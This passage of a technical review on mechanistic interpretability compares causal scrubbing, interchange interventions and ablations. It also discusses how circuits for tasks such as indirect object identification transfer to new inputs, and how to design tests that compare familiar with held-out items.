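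A lookup network could have an entry for each training pair. Two groups of neurons each identify the input pair and give one point to its entry, which needs two points to produce its answer. If the researcher takes one group's activations from 3 + 4 and leaves the other group running on 2 + 5, the entries for those two sums get one point each and neither produces an answer. The network fails even though it has stored the answers to both sums.

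Both pairs can be familiar, so the swap can sometimes distinguish a rule from a lookup table without any held-out items. With 30% of the pairs in the training data, each sum has about 34 familiar pairs. This could be especially useful with language models, whose held-out items are hard to identify.

The result depends on where the researcher makes the swap. Early in the network, the activations still represent the individual numbers, so replacing only the 5 with a 4 would make either network output 6, the answer to 2 + 4. At a late layer that holds only the answer, both networks contain a 7, and swapping it for another 7 cannot show how the network got it. Replacing everything the output depends on is also uninformative, whatever the layer, because the network then outputs the answer to 3 + 4. The swap is useful only where a network using the rule has already produced the sum, one using a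 lookup table would still need to identify the pair, and some activations from the original pair remain.

A swap may affect even a network that uses a rule. In the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues found, the strength of the signal on each circle depends on the difference between the two numbers. That difference is 3 for 2 and 5 but 1 for 3 and 4, although both pairs sum to 7. A swap could therefore change the logits and lower the score of the hypothesis that only the sum matters. Another comment on Redwood Research's post reports that the published hypotheses about modular arithmetic held up "quite well" under scrubbing, but gives no scores.

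### Passing with a wrong hypothesis

Vague hypotheses pass easily because they allow few swaps. For a model that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, the hypothesis that its output represents whether the string is balanced recovers 100% of the loss but explains nothing about the mechanism. If a hypothesis says that an activation identifies the exact pair of numbers, no activation from a different pair can be swapped in at that node. Scrubbing can therefore provide evidence that a model doesn't use a given rule, but almost no evidence that it uses a lookup table instead.

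Errors in a hypothesis can also cancel. Chan and colleagues imagine an induction head that adds 10 to the correct logit, another head that subtracts 3, and other parts that add 3. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head predicts the right total even though it leaves out the other contributions. They don't expect exact cancellation to be common.

A related problem did occur with the parentheses. When the researchers split the third head's input at each position into four terms and took them from different strings, the score rose from 77% to 84% because mixing the strings diluted the misleading signs of imbalance. Chan and colleagues reject this improvement because the new hypothesis also allows all four terms to come from the same string, which would bring the score back down to 77%. They propose letting an opponent add restrictions to a hypothesis to see whether its score changes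 much. They have not worked out what to do when the opponent divides the model into parts in an incompatible way.

Scrubbing also tests a hypothesis only on the chosen dataset. If two features always occur together there, scrubbing cannot show which one a part of the network detects. It also requires suitable inputs to swap, and the dataset may have none for a long text with particular names at particular positions.

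The choice of inputs can even hide a complete failure to generalise. The earlier lookup table stores the answers for 3,830 pairs modulo 113 and guesses on the other 8,939, so it gets about 30.6% of all pairs right. To test the false hypothesis that the table's output represents the correct sum, a researcher replaces each output with the output for a random pair that has the same sum. Accuracy falls from 100% to about 31% on familiar pairs and rises from 1% to about 31% on held-out pairs, but average accuracy over all pairs stays exactly the same. Held-out accuracy rises because the researcher chose the replacement pairs by their correct answer, and some of those pairs are in the table. Scoring familiar and held-out pairs separately would expose the failure.

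### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing checks whether a network's behaviour stays the same after swaps that should not affect it. Swapping activations between 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 should leave the answer at 7 whether the neurons compute the sum or are unused, so this swap can't distinguish the two. An interchange intervention can also use a swap that should change the answer. If the researcher copies all the activations said to represent the sum from a run on 3 + 5 into a run on 2 + 5, the network should answer 8. Copying an unused neuron's activation would leave the answer at 7.

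Interchange interventions are the main tool of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model accurately describes a more complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the simple model predicts.

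The researcher still has to choose which parts of the network to match with which parts of the explanation. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that a bad choice can miss real structure. Distributed alignment search addresses this by learning a direction in the space of activations, which may combine many neurons, and swapping only the component along that direction. This flexibility led to a dispute about what a successful swap means.

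### Can a successful intervention mislead?

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that such a swap can change a model's answer by activating a dormant route that it doesn't normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x using three hidden units, H1 = x, H2 = 0 and H3 = x:

output = 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3 = x

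In a normal run, only H3 carries the number to the output, because the output ignores H1 and H2 is always zero. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Suppose we run the network on 1, but swap in the component from 5 along a direction that combines H1 and H2 equally. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × H2 + H3 = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap produces exactly the output for an input of 5, although H3 has not changed.

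To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into the part that affects the next layer and the part that doesn't. If swapping only the first part had much less effect than swapping the whole direction, they counted the original result as an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check also rejects correct explanations. H3 carries the number, but applying the check to H3 alone raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. This counterexample depends on the length of the direction. They report that the original code rescaled the remaining part to length 1, which they say would strengthen their objection. In this network, however, rescaling raises the output to 5, which removes the objection. The check accepts both H3 and the misleading direction with rescaling and rejects both without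 it, so the toy network casts doubt on the check but not on the possibility of an illusion.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against the experiments on real models. In GPT-2, the directions that Makelov and colleagues found in MLP layers produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, while the model's normal accuracy on the task was 91.6%. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the change in logit difference, which can be large even when the model's answer stays the same. In their factual recall experiment, they also learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Such a direction might just deliver the answer to the other fact, so Wu and colleagues recommend learning from many examples and testing on separate ones.

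Wu and colleagues regard a dormant route as an interesting discovery about the network, not an illusion, which is reasonable if the question is what the network could do. But a mechanism claim is about what produces the behaviour, and in the toy network H1 and H2 don't produce it. Ablation shows this, since zeroing them changes nothing, while zeroing H3 reduces the output to zero.

### Comparing the tests

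Ablation results are not conclusive on their own either. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues this about single attention heads. It is therefore better to use both ablation and swaps.

| Test | What the researcher varies | What can pass wrongly | What can fail wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Activations outside the circuit | A circuit of stored answers, if most prompts are familiar | A correct circuit, if the ablation removes information that every prompt shares |
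| Removal | Activations of the named parts | Parts whose loss causes general damage | Parts that have a backup, or any part if performance is already at its lowest |
| Causal scrubbing | Which of several supposedly equivalent inputs each activation comes from | A vague hypothesis, one whose errors cancel, or one that names a correlated feature | A nearly correct hypothesis whose small errors accumulate over many swaps |
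| Familiar versus held-out | Activations of the named parts, with the two kinds of item scored separately | A "rule" that is really a shared mechanism on which held-out items depend more heavily | A real rule that the network also needs for familiar items |

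## Which mechanism claims held on new inputs, and which failed?

Researchers choose the inputs for all of these tests, so a claim that passes them may still fail on other inputs. The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 is a good example, because its discoverers described its parts in unusual detail and other researchers have since run it on different kinds of sentences.

### What the heads do

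Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Interpretability in the Wild* that GPT-2 completes "Anna and Tom went to the station. Tom gave a ticket to" by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the other. They matched these three steps to groups of attention heads.

1. Duplicate-token heads work at the second "Tom". They attend to the first "Tom" and record its position.
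2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, Tom) work at the last word, "to". They read that record and steer the next group away from Tom.
3. Name-mover heads also work at the last word. They attend mainly to "Anna" and copy it to the output.

Induction heads, together with heads that tag each word with the one before it, provide a second way to do the first step. Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Including the backup heads, the total is 26 heads.

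Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced each head's contribution to a later part of the model with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and kept the heads for which this made the most difference. To test what information the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on, they replaced those heads' signals with signals from other sentences. When the other sentence had the repeated name in a different position, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they replaced the S-inhibition heads' own output. When it had a different name in the same position, the fall was less than 8% as large. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore pass on where the repeated name first appeared, but hardly anything about which name it is.

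All of this evidence comes from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objets. GPT-2 assigns a higher logit to the right name than to the wrong one on 99.3% of such sentences. The circuit is incomplete even on these sentences. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, and found some that left their logit differences 3.09 apart, which is large compared with the intact model's logit difference of 3.56.

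### A circuit that outperforms the model

The three steps imply that the model should do worse when both names appear twice, as in "Anna and Tom went to the station. Anna had a good day. Tom gave a ticket to", because discarding every repeated name would leave none. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 on sentences like this, and its logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. It ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned Tom instead of Anna, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

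The claim correctly predicted which change would do harm, but not how much harm it would do. A model that used only the three steps should favor neither name and be wrong about half the time. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Anna" as well as the second "Tom", but they did not study how the circuit behaved on these sentences.

In 2024, other researchers ran the circuit alone on altered prompts of this kind, and it outperformed the whole model. They call the shortcut responsible "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject. The circuit includes the duplicate-token heads only at S2, because the original sentences repeat no other name. Running the circuit alone therefore ablates the output of these heads at the second "Anna". The S-inhibition heads then get a clear signal that "Tom" appears twice but no such signal about "Anna".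 In the whole model they get both signals, and the model makes more mistakes.

A higher score is a failure here because the circuit is supposed to explain what GPT-2 does, including its errors. Someone who relied on the circuit would expect GPT-2 to handle these sentences well. The circuit's success also depends on the researcher knowing which name is the subject and should be ignored, and working that out is the task the circuit is meant to explain. The researcher uses this knowledge to keep the heads at the subject's second mention and ablate them at the second mention of the other name.

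Researchers can detect this problem from faithfulness scores only if they treat scores above 1 as errors. Suppose the circuit's logit difference on the altered sentences were 3.1 and the empty circuit's were 0. The circuit's faithfulness would then be 3.1 / 1.23, or about 2.5, but capping scores at 1 would make the circuit look perfectly faithful.

The heads may still matter on the new sentences. The 2024 paper is fairly positive about the circuit because it found that GPT-2 reused the circuit's heads on the altered prompts and added connections between them. The failed claim was that the original heads, at the original positions, account for the model's behaviour.

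### Two mechanisms in one circuit

Even without a change in the kind of prompt, a circuit can be faithful and still misleading. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately built discovery sets from two unrelated tasks. One pair consisted of addition ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, in which the model reads what two boxes contain and must then name the object in one of them. Their search method estimated how much each connection in the model mattered, averaged the estimates over 600 prompts, and kept the top 5% of connections. They then scored each circuit on new prompts from both tasks. These are the results for a Llama model with eight billion parameters:

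| Discovery set | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are nearly useless on each other's tasks, so the model evidently handles the tasks differently. But the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. A researcher who saw only the last row might conclude that a single mechanism performs both tasks.

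Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. All three circuits were the same size, so the mixed circuit contained 43% of the addition circuit's connections, yet it matched that circuit's score on addition. Over half of the addition circuit was therefore not needed to reach that score, so a circuit of the same size had room for a second mechanism.

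The pattern was common but not universal. In GPT-2, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences scored −0.47 on indirect object identification, while a mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. With a cruder search method, two of nine task pairs did not fit. In one, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

The same thing could happen with a rule and a memory. If half the discovery set were familiar items and half were held-out ones, the search could return a single circuit that contains both mechanisms and is faithful on both halves. Ablating the whole circuit would then harm performance on familiar and held-out items alike, so the differential effect could be near zero even though the mechanisms were separate.

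### Variants of one task

Researchers usually assume that one task has one mechanism, even when its prompts are worded differently. To test this, Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks. Some variants used three people instead of two, replaced names with "Person X" and "Person Y", or changed which box the question was about. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants in up to three models. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than a margin for random variation in the test prompts, typically about 0.06.

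| Task | Pairs that transferred both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Faithfulness dropped sharply in one test, where a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model read a list of eight boxes and their contents. The circuit found on questions about the first box had a faithfulness of only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on questions about the first box, but the full results give 0.80.) A claim that the model uses the first circuit to look up any box's contents would be badly wrong for the eighth.

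The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms. Three of them swapped names for letters in indirect object identification, and this swap failed in all three models. In GPT-2, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, against 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The circuit for letters scored 0.60 on names, against 0.73 for the names' own circuit. Some of the other failures were slight. In one direction of an entity-binding pair, the borrowed circuit scored 0.92 and the variant's own circuit scored 0.98, a gap that exceeded the margin by less than 0.01.

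One weakness of the counts is that the criterion penalises only shortfalls, so a circuit that outperforms the model passes. The circuit for the eighth box scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, whose own circuit scored 0.80, and this counted as a successful transfer. A circuit found on lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two. Some of these successes would count as failures by the standard applied to S2 hacking, so the count of 43 successes may be too high.

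Second, the margin accounts for variation in the test prompts but not in the discovery set. In GPT-2, a circuit found using only subject-first sentences scored 0.85 on a mixture of name orders, while the circuit found using that mixture scored 0.73 on it. If the search can miss a circuit that scores 0.12 higher, some of the smaller transfer failures may be due to the search rather than to a difference between mechanisms.

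Testing whether circuits transfer is more informative than comparing their lists of connections. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found the most important connections for 1,000 prompts that posed the same task in different templates. The circuits for different templates overlapped very little, and the paper concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. But circuits with different connections can still substitute for each other, as Makou and colleagues found for copying. In the experiments by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58.

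*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that a circuit for matching verbs to their subjects did better, working on other artificial templates and on natural sentences. The researchers also copied the circuit's activations between sentences from different templates, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. The copied activations controlled the verb about as well as activations from the same template did. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than faithfulness alone, because the activations must carry the same information in both templates. However, activations from the simplest template did not work well in the others, although activations from the others worked well in the simplest one, and the circuit failed when the researchers added an adverb before the verb.

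Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts in the discovery set by the connections they appear to rely on, then finding a circuit for each group. In all seven pairs that failed both ways, this grouping largely separated the two variants without using their labels. But the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants in only four of the seven, and randomly chosen groups produced a boundary in two.

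### Simplified models of bracket matching

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the directions in which they vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the simplified network still behaves like the original on new inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict closing brackets whose opening partners were at least ten positions earlier.

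A string's structure is its sequence of opening and closing brackets, whatever their types. For example, "([])" and "{()}" have the same structure, but "()[]" has a different one. The researchers used three kinds of test string.

| Test strings | Original network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| New strings with structures from the training data | 100% |
| Strings with structures absent from the training data | Nearly 100% |
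| Strings nested more deeply than the training data | About 75% |

The network appears to work out how deeply each bracket is nested, then attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys that determine this attention. One method kept only their strongest directions, and another replaced each vector with the centre of a cluster of similar vectors. They calculated the directions and clusters from 1,000 training strings.

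The network simplified to four directions made almost the same predictions as the original on new strings with structures from the training data. On unseen structures, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Clustering produced a similar gap. The strongest directions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These features are often enough for familiar structures, but they don't distinguish a bracket at depth 3 from one at depth 5.

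Keeping only four directions is the same as ablating all the others, so this result is a positive differential effect. The ablated directions mattered little for familiar structures and much more for unseen ones. A researcher who interpreted only the four strongest directions would have explained the network's behaviour on familiar structures but missed part of what lets it generalise.

A third simplification made the opposite error and, like the circuit in GPT-2, overestimated how well the model would do. It put all of the attention on the highest-scoring position, which requires no data to set up. It behaved like the original on both seen and unseen structures but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. On those strings, the original sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention, but its attention to other brackets interferes, and the simplification removes that interference.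 A simplified model can therefore match the original on unseen structures and still differ from it on deeper strings.

The gap on unseen structures could be partly due to the choice of data, since Friedman and colleagues fitted the directions and clusters to training strings. They accept that adding other kinds of string might reduce the gap, but doubt that this would always be enough, because a feature can be important for generalising even if it accounts for little of the variation in the activations.

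Similar gaps appeared in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Reducing the queries and keys to fewer directions changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in new Java code, although deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gaps were largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head, which seems to be an induction head, left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in the other languages.

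### Predicting when a model will be right

A mechanism claim that holds beyond the inputs used to discover it should help predict how a model will behave on new kinds of input. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a known mechanism could be used to identify which of a model's answers were correct after a distribution shift.

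Their methods start from a causal variable, an intermediate result that the model uses to reach its answer. In indirect object identification, the variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. They used distributed alignment search to locate this variable in the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary prompts. They also collected ordinary prompts for which they knew whether the model answered correctly.

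Their first method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the variable still does its job on a new prompt.

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its answer.
2. Copy the activations that represent the variable into runs on several ordinary prompts.
3. Check whether those runs now give the answers that the variable should produce.

For example, suppose the model answers a new prompt with the name that appears first. Copying the variable from that prompt into the sentence about Anna and Tom should then produce "Anna". If it produces "Tom", the model probably didn't use the mechanism properly to answer the new prompt, so the method predicts that the answer is wrong.

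The second method, value probing, takes less compute because it doesn't need these extra runs. It trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value on ordinary prompts, then applies the classifier to the new prompt. If the classifier gives "first" and "second" similar probabilities, the method predicts that the model will answer incorrectly.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, each with two distribution shifts. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table includes one shift from indirect object identification and one from a task that involves judging whether a price lies between two bounds.

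| Method | Prices in a different currency | Names in a different language |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.856 | 0.997 |
| Value probing | 0.777 | 0.611 |
| Classifier trained to detect correct answers, using the causal variable | 0.693 | 0.806 |
| The same kind of classifier, using the last word of the prompt | 0.627 | 0.607 |
| The model's own confidence | 0.631 | 0.767 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts and scored 13.84% higher on average than earlier methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive. Knowledge of the mechanism helped less when it was limited. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the researchers knew little more than how the model handles the format. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.810 there when a distracting passage was added, compared with 0.770 for the model's confidence.

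The price task also shows that success on the original kind of prompt can mislead. On those prompts, the classifier that used the last word scored 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. After the currency changed, the classifier fell to 0.627. It had presumably learned features that correlated with correct answers in the original prompts but did not help produce them.

These results support the mechanism claims, but less strongly than transfer of a circuit would. The method treats a breakdown of the mechanism as a sign that the model's answer is wrong, so the mechanism doesn't have to work on every new prompt. Its near-perfect score on names in another language means that the model was almost always right when the variable worked and wrong when it failed. The claim that the model represents whether the answer is the first or second name is also less detailed than a list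 of 26 heads. It could remain true even if different heads compute this on the new prompts.

Causal importance alone was not enough for good predictions. Some early-layer activations strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was correct, probably because the model computes them easily whether it gets the answer right or wrong.

Predicting behaviour on new inputs may not always require intervention. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using training data that left the rule ambiguous. They could predict the networks' behaviour on new kinds of string from observation alone. This is a toy task, so the result doesn't cancel the advantage of causal variables in Llama.

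### Answering questions from a document

A circuit found on artificial prompts can remain important on more realistic ones. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) studied how three language models answer a question by copying words from a supplied document. They changed the answers to factual questions in the documents, so a document might place Seattle's Space Needle in New York. A model that answers "New York" must be using the document, since its memory would supply "Seattle". For comparison, they also made documents that replaced the answer with something unsuitable, such as a dash, which led the models to answer from memory.

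The two sets of prompts produced circuits with little overlap. For answers from the document, replacing the activations of about ten attention heads reduced the average probability of the original answer below 5%. Answers from memory depended on more than 30 heads and more heavily on MLPs.

Basu and colleagues then ablated the document circuit on three established question-answering datasets (Natural Questions, NQ-Swap and HotPotQA). Accuracy fell much more than when they ablated a random circuit, so the circuit's importance carried over to documents with varied lengths and wording. But a random circuit is a weak baseline. Heads that copy words from a document may be needed for many other tasks, and the researchers did not show that the damage was specific to answering questions. The ablation also does not show that the circuit alone could answer the new questions.

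On the artificial prompts, one head from the circuit attended closely to the answer in the document. When Basu and colleagues used this head on the other datasets to identify the passage each answer came from, it outperformed the methods they compared it with. A head could be important to the network without attending to the right passage, so this result supports the claim about what the head does.

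The researchers also made the models answer from the document instead of from memory. Increasing attention to the answer's position in the document did this for 92% of the questions the models had previously answered from memory, and ablating the main MLPs in the memory circuit did it for 68%. These results come from the prompts used to find the memory circuit, so they support the distinction between the circuits but don't test whether the memory circuit transfers to new prompts.

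### What was new in each case

| Claim tested | What was new | Result | Would a familiar versus held-out test have caught the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's name circuit, with both names repeated | The kind of sentence, compared with the discovery set | Failed by outperforming the model | No |
| One circuit for two tasks | Individual prompts, to the researcher | Faithful, but combined two mechanisms | Only if one mechanism served familiar items and the other held-out items |
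| Circuits moved between variants of a task | The kind of prompt, compared with the discovery set | 43 pairs transferred both ways, 86 one way and 7 neither way | No |
| Four directions for matching brackets | The structures, to both the network and the researcher | Failed by underestimating the network | Yes, if the researcher withheld whole structures |
| Attention to a single bracket, on deeper strings | The kind of string, to both the network and the researcher | Failed by outperforming the network | No |
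| Verb agreement circuit | The template, compared with the discovery set | Mostly held | |
| Causal variables as predictors of correctness | The kind of prompt, compared with the ordinary prompts | Held best where the mechanism was well understood | |
| Document circuit on other datasets | The questions and the kind of document, to the researcher | Remained important | |

For the language models, the table classifies novelty mainly from the researcher's point of view, because nobody checked the prompts against the training data.

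Only the bracket-matching failure on unseen structures clearly fits the familiar versus held-out test, and even that result depends on what counts as an item. The claim about the four directions would pass if training strings were compared with new strings of the same structures, since the simplified network matched the original on those. It fails only when the structures are new. Withholding individual strings is therefore too weak a test, just as withholding 5 + 3 is too weak if the network has trained on 3 + 5.

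The test would not have caught S2 hacking, because memorisation was unlikely to explain the circuit's success. Wang and colleagues filled their templates with random names, so most of the exact sentences, original or altered, were probably not in GPT-2's training data. Both kinds would count as held-out, which leaves no familiar items for comparison. The same is true of the entity-binding prompts, which use random objects and boxes.

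Three of the five pairs of addition variants transferred both ways, but sums such as 10 + 50 are almost certainly in the training data, however the question is phrased. A circuit that retrieved stored answers could transfer from "10 + 50 =" to "What is the sum of 10 and 50?" just as well as one that calculated them. Comparing these circuits' effects on familiar and held-out sums could reveal that a circuit thought to calculate answers actually retrieves them, which testing new phrasings would miss.

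## How should a familiar versus held-out test be designed?

A researcher running a familiar versus held-out test on addition circuits has to know which sums the model trained on, so the design starts with the training data.

### Establishing what is familiar

Researchers can search the training data of a few open language models, including Pythia and OLMo. A search can confirm that a passage is in the data and count its copies, but it doesn't ensure that the passage is comparable to held-out ones. Text that appears often on the web may be simpler or more formulaic than rarer text, and an ablation could affect it differently for that reason alone.

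Eichin and colleagues compared passages that Pythia could recite with passages that it could not, and controlled for the number of copies by dividing both groups into passages with up to five copies in the training data and passages with more. They also found that, on their system, Pythia did not reproduce 10–20% of the passages on a published list of recitable ones word for word, probably because of small numerical differences. Someone who assumed a baseline of 100% would have attributed those failures to the ablation.

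But all of those passages were familiar. Wei, Godbole and colleagues provide true held-out items in *Hubble* (2025), a set of open language models with one or eight billion parameters. They trained the main models in matched pairs. The standard model in each pair learned from web text, and the perturbed model learned from the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted. The researchers randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed from the web text 7,540 documents that matched items in the experiment.

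Chance alone determined which items had no copies, so they make good held-out items. An inserted passage is familiar to the perturbed model but held-out for the standard model, so the two models can also be compared on the same passage. The researcher would have to find the named parts again in the standard model, since they may be in a different place.

A familiar item may have left little trace in the model. Wei and colleagues tried to distinguish inserted passages from withheld ones using the loss of their largest perturbed model. The probability of ranking an inserted passage above a withheld one was 0.539 for passages with one copy, 0.732 for 16 copies and 1.0 for 256, where guessing gives 0.5. A researcher therefore can't use a model's confidence to establish that a passage was absent from its training data. If each familiar item appeared only once in training, the model may hold hardly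 any memories of them to ablate. Varying the number of copies allows a more specific prediction, that ablating a memory store should harm items with 64 copies more than items with 4.

Hubble also includes items that resemble "pint". Its WinoGrande questions require choosing which of two nouns fits a blank, and some have a nearly identical twin with the opposite answer. The perturbed models did worse on the twins of questions they had trained on than on unseen questions, perhaps because they gave the answer stored for the original question. If so, ablating the store should raise accuracy on the twins, whereas general damage probably would not.

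### Recited passages that the model guessed

A model can also complete a familiar passage without having memorised it. Researchers often call a passage memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026), in *Guess or Recall?*, argue that a significant proportion of these completions are guesses. One of their examples is a series of drawing commands containing Y2, Y3, Y4 and Y5, whose pattern is easy to continue.

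Small classifiers were trained to sort passages using only the attention weights of three Pythia models. They were judged by F1 score, which is high if a classifier finds most members of a category and includes few others. The lowest-scoring category reached 64.7% under an earlier scheme based on copies and templates, and 89.0% under a new scheme with three categories: guessed, recalled and not memorised. Three categories are easier to sort than four, but after a correction for this, the new scheme still scored 83.6%, compared with 63.7% for the best four-category scheme.

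The attention weights that identified guessed passages were mostly in lower layers, and those that identified recalled passages were in the last few layers. Dentan and colleagues did no ablations and studied only one family of models, so they have not shown that models use separate mechanisms to guess and to recall passages. Their result is still a good reason to distrust a familiar set chosen only because the model can recite it.

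Suppose that 40% of the passages in such a set are guessable, and that ablating a memory store lowers recitation of the other passages from 100% to 10%. Recitation over the whole set then falls by 54 points instead of 90, which understates the effect on memory. Ablating heads that only continue patterns could lead to a worse error, which is mistaking those heads for a memory store, because recitation would fall by 40 points while held-out prose without such patterns would be unaffected.

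One remedy is to include held-out passages with the same kinds of pattern. With Hubble, the researcher can also give each inserted passage to the standard model. If that model completes a passage it has never seen, the passage is guessable and doesn't belong in the familiar set.

### Matching difficulty

Familiar items are usually easier for a network than held-out ones, and this alone can produce a differential effect. An item's margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer, so the network is right when the margin is above zero. In an invented example, a network's margin is 6 on every familiar item and 2 on every held-out item, and an ablation lowers both by 3. The table includes weaker and stronger versions of this ablation.

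| Fall in every margin | Familiar margin | Familiar accuracy | Held-out margin | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | −1 | 0% |
| 7 | −1 | 0% | −5 | 0% |

When the margins fall by 3, the differential effect is 100 points in accuracy, the largest possible, but 3 − 3 = 0 in margins. The ablation lowers both kinds of margin equally, but only the held-out items fail because their margins were smaller to begin with.

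Someone who had recorded only accuracy could still discover this by grading the ablation. A researcher can replace part of an activation instead of all of it:

new activation = (1 − s) × original + s × replacement

Here s runs from 0 (no ablation) to 1 (full ablation), and removing more parts of the same kind increases the damage further. In the invented network, familiar accuracy eventually collapses too. If the network had a separate memory, familiar accuracy should level off no matter how much of the rule was removed.

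Eichin and colleagues' graded ablations show how informative the whole curve can be. As they zeroed more of the parameters in Pythia's input embeddings, recitation failed and predictions on the comparison passages got worse at the same time. The two did not occur together when they ablated selected parameters inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) combines graded interventions with a control. Suppressing certain neurons stopped small recurrent networks from switching between two states, and amplifying them made the networks overshoot. Manipulating neurons outside the proposed mechanism left the switching intact.

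The researcher can also compare familiar and held-out items with similar margins. In the invented network, any familiar items that start at 2 would fall to −1 and fail like the held-out ones. But familiar items with unusually low margins may be the ones the network never memorised, so matching on margin can exclude the memorised items that the test is about. It is safer to match on properties that don't depend on training, such as passage length or the number of carries in a sum. Random assignment, as in Hubble, balances all such properties on average.

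Margins are not a perfect scale either, since a fall from 6 to 3 may not represent the same amount of damage as a fall from 2 to −1. *Buy three but get only two*, a paper on experiments with two factors, discusses Loftus's 1978 warning that two additive effects can look like an interaction if the measurement is nonlinearly related to the underlying quantity. However, no sensible rescaling can turn a fall into a rise, or no change into a fall. An ablation that lowers held-out margins and leaves familiar margins unchanged is therefore much better evidence of an interaction than one that lowers both by different amounts.

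### Random and rival ablations

The parts in a random ablation should match the named parts in number, layer and typical activation size. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) sets a similar standard, and also tests its whole procedure blind on models with known mechanisms. The networks that Doshi and colleagues trained on corrupted sums could serve as the known models here. A procedure that can't find the rule neurons and memory neurons in those networks is unlikely to find them in a language model.

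Matched controls can have effects of their own. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports on swapping the activations of certain "hub" components between prompts for two stages of a memory task. In one direction, the swap lowered the probability of the model's original answer by 72 percentage points. A control swap in the same layers lowered it by 12 points, so only 60 points of the drop are specific to the hubs.

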